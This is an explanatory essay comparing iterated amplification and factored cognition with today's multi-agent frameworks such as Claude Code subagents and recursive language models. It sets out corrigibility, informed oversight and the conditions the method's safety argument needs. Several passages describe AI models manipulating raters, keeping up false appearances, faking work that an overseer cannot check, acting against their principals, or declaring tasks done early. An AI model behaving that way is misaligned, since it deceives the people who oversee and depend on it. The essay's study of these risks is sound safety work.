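# Iterated amplification and AI agent frameworks: which safety assumptions were lost between them

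## What amplification, factored cognition and agent frameworks are

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge unaided. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI when the main paper on the method appeared in 2018, developed it as a way to keep AI under human direction once it surpassed human ability. In his scheme, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of a model answer those, and the model then learns to give the combined answer on its own. Agent frameworks are newer and far more widely used software. They also split hard tasks among several copies of a model, mostly to get more work done. The two designs look similar in outline. Christiano's came with a safety argument and a list of conditions it depends on, and it is an open question how much of that reasoning still applies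 to the frameworks.

### Model calls and context windows

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, and one round of this is a call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a chat feels continuous only because the software resends the whole conversation with each call.

The context window is everything a model can draw on in one call, including its own reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages. Anthropic's current Claude models take up to a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate, which is enough for most documents people encounter at work. But Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect called "context rot", so there is still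 a reason to give a model less text than it can take.

### Why some tasks are hard to train on

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better on some measure, called the training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can demonstrate or grade driving and photo labelling. Neither source works for designing a city's transit system, setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, because no single person can do the job or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Economic growth over several years could provide a signal for economic policy, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

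The usual workaround is to train on something easier to measure. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and roughly correlates with long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard to raise satisfaction scores may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because they have more ways to raise the score without providing the benefit it stood for.

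### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification tries to build a training signal for hard tasks out of signals for easy ones. It uses a person, H, and a model, X. In the amplification step, H splits a question into sub-questions for several copies of X, then combines their answers into an answer to the original question. H and the copies together are slower than X alone but somewhat more capable. In the distillation step, X learns to produce the group's answers in a single call. The improved X then helps H with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

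OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) bases its method on two assumptions about people. The first is that a person who cannot do a large task can still identify its smaller parts. For example, someone defending a collection of servers and routers can consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest tasks directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

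X is supposed to learn what counts as a good answer, along with the skill of answering, from how H chooses the sub-questions and weighs the replies. Nobody writes down a goal for X to maximise. Whether X would learn this safely depends on seven conditions, including that the copying is faithful and that hard tasks can be broken into easier ones. The 2018 experiments could provide little evidence on either condition in practice, because they covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

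### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research group, asked whether hard thinking can be broken into parts. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses that term for mechanisms that divide learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, and explains it with a thought experiment. The experiment starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Next, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Finally, every copy gets 100 copies of its own.

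The first layer adds 25 hours of work, and the second adds 2,500, which is more than a working year. A third layer would add well over a century of working years. Yet no one in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes, and hardly anyone knows the top question. Ought wanted to know what such a tree could do and what it could not do at any size. For example, could it learn a branch of physics that takes one student three years? In January 2016 Christiano had already named the idealised version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a copy of the same person, who can do the same, without end. Iterated amplification is an attempt to approximate that tree with a trained model, since nobody could run it with real people.

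### Agent frameworks

An agent framework is software that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it tools. The model can output a request to search the web, open a file or run a command. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task is done. Many frameworks also let the model delegate work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can start a subagent, which is a separate run with its own context window, instructions and permitted tools. The subagent completes its task and sends back a summary. By default, it can start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation.

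Developers delegate to subagents for practical reasons. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegating when a task means reading dozens of files, when several jobs are independent, and when finished work needs a review by a run that does not start from the assumptions behind it. The guide also warns that every subagent uses tokens and adds a layer between the developer and the work. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that keeping material out of the lead agent's context is a bigger benefit than speed. The review and the limits on tools have some bearing on safety, but these reasons do not include the problem Christiano started from, a task no person can grade.

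### One question, two designs

Suppose the manager of a small clinic has two offers for a ten-year lease on scanning equipment and wants to know which is riskier. Each contract is 150 pages long. The manager can easily read any one clause, but would struggle to keep all 300 pages in mind while comparing the contracts.

In iterated amplification, questions like this one come up during training. At first the model's answers are random, so the person answers only questions that need no help, such as whether a clause lets the scanner's owner raise the rent without notice. The model learns to answer questions of that size. The person then takes a larger question, such as how much the clinic could owe in total under the first contract, and answers it by asking copies of the model about individual clauses. The model learns to answer these larger questions directly. When the comparison of the leases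 comes up, the person asks the copies for the worst-case cost of each lease, who can cancel and when, and who pays for a breakdown, then weighs the replies. A clinic with small reserves might mind a sudden cancellation more than a high rent, and the model is meant to learn such judgments about what matters along with the facts.

The model trains on the question and the final answer, without the sub-questions in between. (In the 2018 version, a second model did learn the person's way of splitting questions, but it was used to produce more training data.) The finished system takes in the two contracts and replies. Christiano and colleagues described the hierarchy of questions as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expected the finished model to work in some other way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They saw this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces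 can be much less efficient. But the manager gets no list of sub-answers to check, so any assurance has to come from how the training went.

With an agent framework, the manager gives the same two files to a model that is already trained. The lead call writes an instruction for each contract, perhaps to list every clause under which the clinic could owe more than the stated rent. Two subagents each read one contract and return a summary, and the lead call compares the summaries and answers. By Anthropic's estimate, the 300 pages come to about 120,000 tokens, which would fit in one context window with plenty of room left, but the lead call may well split the job anyway to keep its own context short. An ordinary subagent sees the instruction but not the conversation behind it. If the manager mentioned the thin reserves earlier and the lead call leaves them out of the instructions, neither subagent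 will have that reason to look for cancellation clauses.

Next week the manager asks about another pair of leases, and the framework splits the work again. The model is no better at it, because nothing in the first run changed it. Here the framework produces every answer by splitting the work, and the manager can read the subagents' transcripts to see what they did. But a model chose the sub-questions and weighed the replies. In Christiano's design the person did both, which is how the person's goals entered the system.

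Dividing work for training and dividing it at run time are less distinct than the example suggests. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that iterated amplification resembles algorithms that break problems up while solving them, but said it differs in starting without a training signal. Ought itself moved to run-time division. In September 2022 it released a software library for programs built from many model calls, along with a tutorial. The tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems whose developers supervise the steps of reasoning with systems whose developers supervise only the result, and presents factored cognition as a precondition for supervising steps. A developer who runs an agent framework can also save the results and train on them. To tell which design a system uses, one therefore needs to know who split up the work and what happens to the split afterwards,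 as well as how the calls are arranged.

### A short timeline

- December 2014 to 2016: Christiano set out the ideas in a series of online essays. An early one described bootstrapping, in which a person with a model's help becomes a better judge and can therefore train a better model. The definition of HCH followed in January 2016.
- May 2018: Ought presented its factored cognition project.
- October 2018: Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the paper on iterated amplification, and OpenAI announced it.
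- September 2022: Ought released its library and tutorial for programs made of model calls.
- October 2022: Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library for linking model calls to each other and to tools.
- March 2023: Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and had it write and work through its own list of subtasks.
- June 2025: Anthropic published the design of Claude's research feature. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans a search and launches several subagents to carry it out in parallel.
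- 2025 and 2026: Subagents became a standard part of programming tools, and developers began to train models in delegation itself, with rewards for the final result.

### Four views of what happened

The order of events alone does not show that iterated amplification developed into agent frameworks. Dividing work is an old idea, and an engineer whose model was losing track of a long document could think of it without having heard of Christiano. Whether or not agent frameworks descend from amplification, there are four views of what happened to the safety assumptions and to the problems that the early work left open.

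The first view is that the frameworks inherited amplification's benefits, because work in small, readable steps is easier to oversee whatever the reason for dividing it. The second is that developers kept the division of work but not the conditions that were supposed to make it safe. The third is that engineers arrived at the structure independently and are now rediscovering its problems one at a time, so no assumptions were lost because none were passed on. The fourth is that amplification would not have worked anyway, and its assumptions were not worth keeping.

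## The safety argument for iterated amplification, step by step

Christiano's safety argument for iterated amplification is informal, as he said himself, but it is structured like a proof by induction. If the first system behaves acceptably and each round of training preserves this, the much stronger system at the end should behave acceptably too. Each step depends on an assumption that could turn out to be false.

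### How the 2018 procedure trains a model

Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the composite of a person H and several copies of a model X. Given a question Q, H writes a sub-question Q₁ and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H reads A₁ before writing Q₂, so later sub-questions can build on earlier replies. After a fixed number of rounds, k, H gives a final answer A. The software stores the exchange as a transcript:

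τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

One of the paper's test tasks shows how a model can learn from this. The task is to find where a card in a 64-card deck ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find where the card in position 5 goes after 40 shuffles, H first asks X where it goes after 20. If X answers 17, H asks where a card in position 17 goes after 20 shuffles and gives X's reply, 52, as the final answer. X can help only because it has already learned to answer questions about 20 shuffles, which H had earlier split into two sets of ten. The splitting stops at questions about a single shuffle, whose answers H looks up directly.

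In each round, H splits a question once, and X answers each part in a single call. Nobody ever runs a deep tree of questions. The depth builds up during training, because X's quick answers already reflect the work of earlier, weaker teams.

A person could not keep this up for long, so a second model, H′, learns to do H's part. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software stores the transcripts.
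2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which sub-question to ask next and what final answer to give.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The software keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to predict those final answers from the questions alone.

Each process changes the data that the others use. As X improves, H sees different replies and makes different decisions, so H′ needs new examples throughout training. X learns from a team that includes copies of itself, so the team improves whenever X does.

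### What the experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues first wanted to know whether this loop would learn anything. Training could easily have been unstable, because nothing outside the loop supplies correct answers and X imitates a target that keeps changing. They tried five tasks: tracking a repeated shuffle, finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, summing a function over every input that fits a pattern, measuring the distance between two points in a network, and identifying which of several separate trees a point belongs to.

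For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. The models trained with amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because the researchers first had to produce each training answer with three to ten calls to both models used in amplification.

Amplification needed far fewer expert examples than direct training. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task. At one minute per example, 24,000 would take a person 400 hours, and ten million would take about 80 years of full-time work. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" predicts that realistic tasks will need many more demonstrations than the toy ones, because predicting how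 a person handles messy questions might require a high-quality language model. Such models were scarce in 2018 but are now easy to get.

The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so the authors acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can divide interesting real-world questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They also chose tasks with computable answers so that they could check the results, although the method is meant for tasks without such answers. The training questions had to include every kind of sub-question that might come up, and for a realistic task someone would have to design that mix carefully.

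The tasks also involve no value judgments. A question about the distance between two points has one right answer and gives a model no opportunity to be manipulative. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can learn, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model trained this way on harder questions would be safe.

### HCH, the system that training approximates

If training goes well, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) describes what happens if the team keeps growing. The process starts with a model that does nothing, so a person who has it as a helper is effectively working alone. Next, the person consults a model that answers as the unaided person would, which makes a team with two layers. Amplifying again adds a third. Under some fairly mild assumptions, the series settles on a fixed system, which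 Christiano calls Ω and considers very similar to HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. No computer could run Ω, but its short definition makes it useful in an argument. If Ω cannot do a task, no amount of amplification will produce a system that can.

The tree's capabilities depend on how its members communicate. In weak HCH, a copy of the person can only receive a question, ask further copies questions, and return an answer. In strong HCH, the copies can also message each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory. Zhu (2018) describes this distinction in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views. Zhu notes that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, whereas Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

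Christiano's hardest example is writing a very good textbook on general relativity when each copy of the person lasts one day and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible to teach anyone relativity in a day from that starting point, so the copies would have to explain it correctly together without any of them understanding it. Zhu thought that weak HCH would struggle with this. In strong HCH, the knowledge could accumulate in the shared memory, with people acting as workers who each process a little of it, though Zhu was somewhat confused about how that would work in detail. If the understanding is held in a structure that no member grasps, it is also harder to argue that the whole is sensible because each person in it is.

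The trained model does not have to reason like a tree itself, so the argument requires showing both that the ideal tree would be safe and capable and that a model trained to match it would be too.

### The loop and what it has to preserve

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, wrote the whole cycle as one line of code:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The induction works only if both operations preserve good behaviour, in a fairly modest sense of "good". *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) gives the example of an AI that has to paint a wall. The AI counts as aligned if it is trying to use the colour its owner wants, even if it guesses the wrong colour or paints badly. Christiano, who commented on part of Nguyen's draft, added that his method was intended to prevent catastrophes that an AI causes on purpose,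 not really catastrophic mistakes.

Cotra listed three properties that the loop seemed to need and cautioned that they were probably not sufficient. Christiano's essays and other people's explanations of his plan bring the total to seven conditions. None of the seven is about efficiency, which Christiano treated as a separate test. Nguyen reports Christiano's estimate that a safe system would need to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives, since otherwise competition would push developers towards the unsafe ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) also separates the two, with two criteria for alignment and two for competitiveness.

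### Condition 1: a good base

A single call has to behave acceptably on small questions. Cotra imagined training the first model by imitation until it could do a personal assistant's job nearly as well as H, which is a demanding starting point. The 2018 version requires less, because X starts out answering at random and first learns to copy H's answers to questions H can answer alone. Zhu described an intermediate starting point, a question-answering system with so little time to reflect that the overseer could recognise anything dangerous it did.

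In all three versions a person supplies the good behaviour, on questions small enough for that person to judge.

### Condition 2: sound combination

Christiano uses the term capability amplification for building a slow, strong system out of a fast, weak one. In his example, a model cannot determine whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with 20 seconds asks the model how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The team of person and model has answered a question that the model could not answer alone. Condition 2 is that the team also behaves as acceptably as its members.

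A group of well-intentioned agents can still fail to do what its operator wants. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes the subgoal of increasing views. Another group pursues that subgoal very competently without understanding its purpose, for instance by counting each view three times. None of the agents is trying to cheat the operator, but each time a task is delegated, its purpose can be lost. Zhu agreed that after a hundred layers of delegation, we should expect an extremely distorted version of what the operator cares about.

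Christiano's answer was to preserve a different property, corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people work out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control, and helps ensure that all this continues. Researchers had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as not resisting an off switch.

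Corrigibility is supposed to pass from an AI to its successor more reliably than values do. An AI that is slightly wrong about what people want would normally pass the error on to any system it helps build, and that system might add its own errors. A corrigible AI with the same error still knows that people would prefer it corrected, so it tries to build a successor that shares their preferences and not its own. Christiano called this region of self-correcting designs a broad "basin of attraction". He compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where someone who slips slightly slides back towards the middle.

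If corrigibility has no such basin, the induction has to preserve people's values exactly through every round, and nobody thought it could. Christiano gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. He also granted that a model that merely learned to be corrigible could still fail on unusual inputs. Nguyen describes how an AI could become less corrigible over time. An AI that wants approval may find that slightly sloppy work earns more of it, because the work gets done faster, and so gradually become less careful.

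Experiments have done little to settle the question. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no one had followed up the proposal with empirical work.

### Condition 3: faithful distillation

The fast model has to reproduce the team's good behaviour as well as its answers. By Cotra's wording, it must not lose important parts of what H values or gain aims the team never had.

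The 2018 experiments used plain imitation, and Zhu did not think that would be enough. Each copy loses small details, so after a hundred rounds one could not be very confident in the result. In the fuller plan, imitation only gets the new model started. Most of the assurance comes from further training in which the amplified team rewards the model for good work and questions it about its reasons.

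This requires informed oversight: the overseer must know enough about what the learner did, and why, to reward it correctly. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem with two agents. A weak agent A produces an output y, and a strong agent B gives it a reward B(y), which B wants to match the output's real value, U(y). If B can estimate that value at least as well as A can, A does best by making a genuine effort. But B may be unable to do this even if it is smarter than A. For example, a bookkeeper might write down a plausible total without adding up the receipts. An employer who is much better at arithmetic, but sees only the total, may well praise the work.

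Zhu's remedy is to audit the learner at random intervals. The team examines the learner's justifications in great detail and penalises any sign of subversion so heavily that cheating is not worth the risk. This works only if the team is stronger than the learner, an advantage the loop is meant to provide. In Nguyen's terms, amplification raises a system's ability by some amount a, and distillation loses a smaller amount d, so each round gains a − d. For capability, d is purely a loss, but it is also the margin by which the team outclasses the model it is checking. The aims of capability and oversight therefore conflict, because this margin shrinks as the model absorbs more of the team's abilities.

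Even a strong auditor needs an account of the model's reasoning to examine, and Zhu conceded that nothing guarantees this account will match the actual reasoning. Zhu called producing comprehensible descriptions of what goes on inside a model a major open problem. The 2018 experiments did not address this problem, since X learned from question-answer pairs and never had to explain its reasoning.

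### Condition 4: a human-given goal

The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and Cotra used the comparison to explain it. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves. In the amplification step, a slow search runs the network many times to look ahead. In the distillation step, the network learns to predict what the search will choose. But iterated amplification has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who won.

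Christiano and colleagues considered this the main difference between their method and earlier ones. X has to learn its goal from how H combines the answers, as in the clinic lease example. If there were an outside measure of quality, they wrote, a person would not need to propose the sub-questions, and an AI could search for whatever best predicted the measure.

The condition allows rewards, depending on where they come from. The paper suggests that many important applications would probably involve learning a reward function from Amplifyᴴ(X) and then training X to maximise it. Cotra distinguishes broad reinforcement learning, in which people reward a model according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences, from narrow reinforcement learning, in which they reward each choice according to how reasonable it looks. Broad training can discover strategies that no person would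 think of, including ones that exploit whatever the reward failed to capture. Christiano's plan uses narrow training, with a human-led team as the judge, and relies on amplification to make up for the ability lost by giving up broad training.

### Condition 5: reliability

The safety argument requires that failures not compound as the number of calls grows. The training curves from 2018 show mild compounding. A team working on questions at one level of difficulty was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because the team needed several correct replies for each correct answer. X was then less accurate than the team, because X was still learning to imitate it.

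In the toy tasks this meant a few more wrong numbers, but Christiano was concerned about copies that occasionally act against the people they work for. A large enough tree will almost certainly contain some of these copies, and Nguyen points out that the damage is worse if one of them helps design later systems. Christiano proposed reliability amplification, in which several copies work on the same question so that the group fails less often than any single copy.

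### Condition 6: security

Extra copies don't help when the same input makes all of them fail. Zhu mentions a weirdly compelling argument that causes a group of well-behaved agents to "go insane". Nguyen's example is an image classifier that labels nearly everything correctly but gets certain easy-looking pictures wrong with complete confidence. The safety argument holds only if such inputs become harder to find as the system grows. Christiano called this security amplification. His leading idea for achieving it, meta-execution, was to divide the input into pieces so small that no copy sees enough of it to go wrong.

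That would make condition 3 harder to meet. The learner's own output might be one of the dangerous inputs, so the team would have to inspect it in small pieces too, and an overseer who sees only fragments is less able to tell what the learner is doing.

### Condition 7: divisibility

The argument requires that hard questions can be split into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues stated this key assumption in a weak form, which is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. The split can be very inefficient. Even if ten copies together are only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and they lack the career interests and office politics that hinder human organisations. Since those organisations still outperform individuals, Christiano and colleagues thought the assumption likely to hold for real tasks.

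Cotra's version is much stronger. It requires that some people be above a threshold of general ability, meaning that with enough time, memory and helpers like themselves, they could solve any problem that any intelligence could solve.

The weak version does not imply the strong one, because a model that improves in every round can still level off if the improvements shrink. Christiano calls such a ceiling an obstruction. He defined it as a division of all possible models into a lower and an upper group, such that no amount of help makes a model in the lower group as good as any in the upper group. He suggested the relativity textbook as a possible example.

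Zhu defended the strong version with arithmetic about Fermat's last theorem. If a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 IQ points multiplies the time by 100, then a person with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years (2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100), which a large enough tree could supply. The calculation assumes that more time can always make up for less ability. If some people would never have certain ideas, no amount of extra time would be enough.

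Skills that people cannot put into words are another difficulty. Zhu thought a tree of people could play Go by searching through possible moves, and could recognise images by checking features one at a time. Translation looked harder, since a fluent speaker often cannot say why a phrase sounds right. Christiano thought the system would at some point have to rely on a statistical pattern without breaking it down further.

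### What Christiano considered unsolved

In mid-2018 Zhu listed the open problems that Christiano thought most important:

- guaranteeing reliability and security in the worst case, which conditions 5 and 6 require;
- extracting useful information from a model's internal workings, which informed oversight under condition 3 depends on;
- defining corrigibility precisely enough to show that the basin exists and that trained models will stay in it, which bears on conditions 2 and 3;
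- amplifying ability without introducing bad behaviour, including whether one can safely decompose every task that matters, which covers conditions 2 and 7.

That leaves only the first and fourth conditions off the list, and the fourth is a choice the developer can make. Christiano was more hopeful about some of the remaining problems than others. He described capability amplification as less tractable than his other research problems and thought it would suit philosophically minded researchers better than machine learning ones. The 2018 paper, which appeared a few months after Zhu's list, argued that people can divide real tasks but left a convincing demonstration to future work. Zhu described the whole agenda as "not very close" to complete and complained that people kept mistaking Christiano's optimism about these problems for a claim to have solved them.

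## How agent frameworks divide work among model calls

Agent frameworks normally call a model without changing it, and their designs differ mainly in who plans the work. In early frameworks, either a programmer planned the work in advance or the model chose each step as it went. In the newest, the model writes a short program that starts the other model calls.

| Design | Who splits the task | What each call sees | Who checks the parts |
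|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop with tools | The model, step by step | The whole history, until the window fills | The same model |
| Fixed chain of prompts | A programmer, in advance | Whatever the programmer passes on | Whatever tests the programmer adds |
| Lead agent with subagents | The lead model, or the user | An instruction and some standing files | The lead model, sometimes a separate reviewer |
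| Script written by a model | A model, in code, before the run | An instruction that the script supplies | Often other model calls |
| Recursive language model | A model, in code, during the run | A slice of the input and a question | Nobody by default, though the top call can |
| Iterated amplification, for comparison | A person, or a model imitating one | One sub-question | The person, while combining the answers |

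### Loops and chains

An agent framework that runs a model in a single loop with tools spreads a task over many calls without really dividing it, since each call gets the whole history so far. AutoGPT went a little further by having the model write its own list of subtasks, but the same model then did the work and decided when each subtask was finished.

As the history grows, many frameworks use compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes three problems that arise when its Claude models work for a long time in one context window. Claude may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. It can also drift from the original goal, because every summary loses some detail, which may include an instruction not to do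 something.

LangChain is named after the other early design, the chain. A programmer writes several prompts in advance, and the output of each becomes part of the input to the next. For the clinic with two leases, the first prompt might list the payment clauses in a contract, the second work out the worst-case cost, and the third compare the costs of the two contracts. The programmer can test each prompt separately on contracts whose costs are already known. This design gives a person more control over how the work is split than any other framework design. But the programmer has to foresee the kinds of contracts involved, and Anthropic found that fixed workflows tend to be generic because they have to cover every case.

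### Lead agents and subagents

A lead agent reads the request and then decides how to divide the work, as in Claude's research feature, whose design Anthropic published in June 2025. The Decoder reports that the feature also has a separate subagent for citations. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that "the essence of search is compression", meaning that each subagent reads a great deal and passes on only what seems most important.

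Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. The advantage was largest for questions with many independent parts, such as naming all the board members of a long list of companies. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using nearly four times as many tokens.

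The design works poorly for some tasks. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* gives coding as an example, because the parts of a coding task depend closely on one another. Even so, programming tools adopted subagents quickly. When OpenAI made subagents generally available in its programming agent, Codex, in March 2026, Willison (2026) noted that support for them was already widespread among coding agents.

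This is partly because programming involves a lot of reading. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends starting with tasks such as exploring code, running tests and summarising, and warns that agents editing code at the same time can create conflicts. OpenAI similarly advises developers who build on GPT-6 Astra to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent.

The decision to delegate has been moving from the user to the model. In mid-2026, Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI had a setting called Ultra that lets ChatGPT delegate without being asked when parallel work would significantly improve speed or quality. In Claude Code, the model already decides when to delegate, using a short description of each kind of subagent's purpose.

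Developers also limit delegation. Codex allowed one layer of subagents by default in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", raising costs and making behaviour less predictable. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and, by default, up to 20 running at once, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total in a session.

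A new Claude Code subagent gets a task message from the lead agent, its own general instructions, the project's files of standing instructions and a snapshot of the code's state. The built-in subagents for exploring and planning skip the last two to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that the lead agent still has the project's rules when it reads the results. If a subagent must follow one of those rules itself, such as ignoring a certain folder, the user should repeat it in the request.

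Another kind of subagent, called a fork, starts with the entire conversation. In the lease example, a fork's context would include the fact that the clinic has thin reserves. It would also include any mistaken assumption from the conversation, which is why Anthropic recommends a subagent with fresh context for unbiased analysis. A developer must therefore choose between a subagent whose context includes the task's purpose and one that can analyze the task independently. The choice matters for sound combination, the second of amplification's conditions, because each delegation can drop the task's purpose.

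Claude Code lets developers remove tools from subagents and shows users the subagents' permission requests in the main session. In auto mode, a classifier examines a subagent's actions as it works, then reviews the work and the final report before the lead agent gets the report. Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default. The lead agent usually has to notice whether a summary is accurate without having read the files behind it.

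### Plans written as code

In May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code. For a large task, the model writes a JavaScript program with special functions that start one subagent, start one for each item in a list, or start several and wait for all of them to finish. The program keeps the intermediate results, so the main conversation receives only the final answer. The program resembles a LangChain-style chain, except that a model writes it for the task at hand.

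A program like this makes it easy to add checks. In Claude Code's built-in research workflow, agents cross-check other agents' claims. The workflow leaves out claims that fail and, according to Anthropic, lists a claim as unverified if the checkers could not examine it. Anthropic also suggests giving each rule in a project its own checking agent, or having several agents attempt the same task and another choose the best result. The checkers are typically model calls too. Starting a checker in a fresh context means it has no earlier work of its own to defend, but doesn't add any knowledge that the model lacks.

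A person can inspect the plan before anything runs. In an interactive session, Claude Code may show the planned phases and offer the full script, depending on the user's permission settings. It never does this when another program starts the session. The script is easier to follow than a lead agent that makes up its plan as it goes, but a reader can't tell from it what the subagents will find or how well they will judge it.

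Some of these systems carry lessons from one run to the next. A Claude Code subagent can keep a folder of notes between conversations. Anthropic also suggests a workflow that searches past sessions for corrections the user keeps making, tests whether each would have prevented a real mistake, and adds the best ones to the project's instructions. Anthropic uses the word "distill" for that last step, but the lessons go into a text file that people can read and edit, and the model doesn't change.

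### Recursive Language Models

In most designs the user's request still goes into the main model's context window, however long it is. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep it out. Suppose that a chain of clinics has 100 leases of 150 pages each and wants to know which ones let the owner raise the rent without notice. By the earlier estimate the leases come to about six million tokens, and GPT-5, the main model in the experiments, can take 272,000. The system would handle the question roughly like this:

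1. The software stores the whole prompt, leases included, as a variable in a Python session. The top call gets only a short description of it, with its length, its first few words and how to read more.
2. The model writes code to see how the text is organised, perhaps by searching for the heading that begins each lease.
3. More code cuts the text at those headings and goes through the slices in a loop, asking a model about the rent clauses in each one. The answers go into another variable.
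4. The software shows the top call only the length and the beginning of whatever the code printed. The model can then write more code, for example to count the answers or ask again where one is missing.
5. When the code puts something in a variable named Final, the software stops and returns it as the answer.

The top call's context may never contain a complete lease, or even a complete list of the answers. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens to the call's history, a 272,000-token window has room for about 136 turns, and each turn can start any number of further calls.

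Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary agent that can also run code and delegate. That agent holds the prompt in its context window, so it has to summarise a long one. It also has to write its final answer in one go, which limits the answer's length. Most importantly, it has to word every delegation separately, so it can delegate only a few tasks. A loop in a program can make a call for every line of a document, or for every pair of lines, which would be 499,500 calls for a document of 1,000 lines.

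The researchers tested the method on questions about large code collections (CodeQA), questions that require several documents out of a thousand (BrowseComp-Plus), and questions that depend on nearly every entry in a list (OOLONG) or nearly every pair of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). At recursion depth 0, the model can use code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, its code can make ordinary model calls. At greater depths, the called models can also write code and call other models. GPT-5 was the top-level model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

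| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The OOLONG-Pairs result is the most striking. Its inputs are about 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right. Dividing the work can evidently help even when the model could read the whole input at once. The average cost rose from 16 cents a question for GPT-5 alone to 39 cents at depth 3. This test has only 20 questions, so the differences between neighbouring depths could partly be luck.

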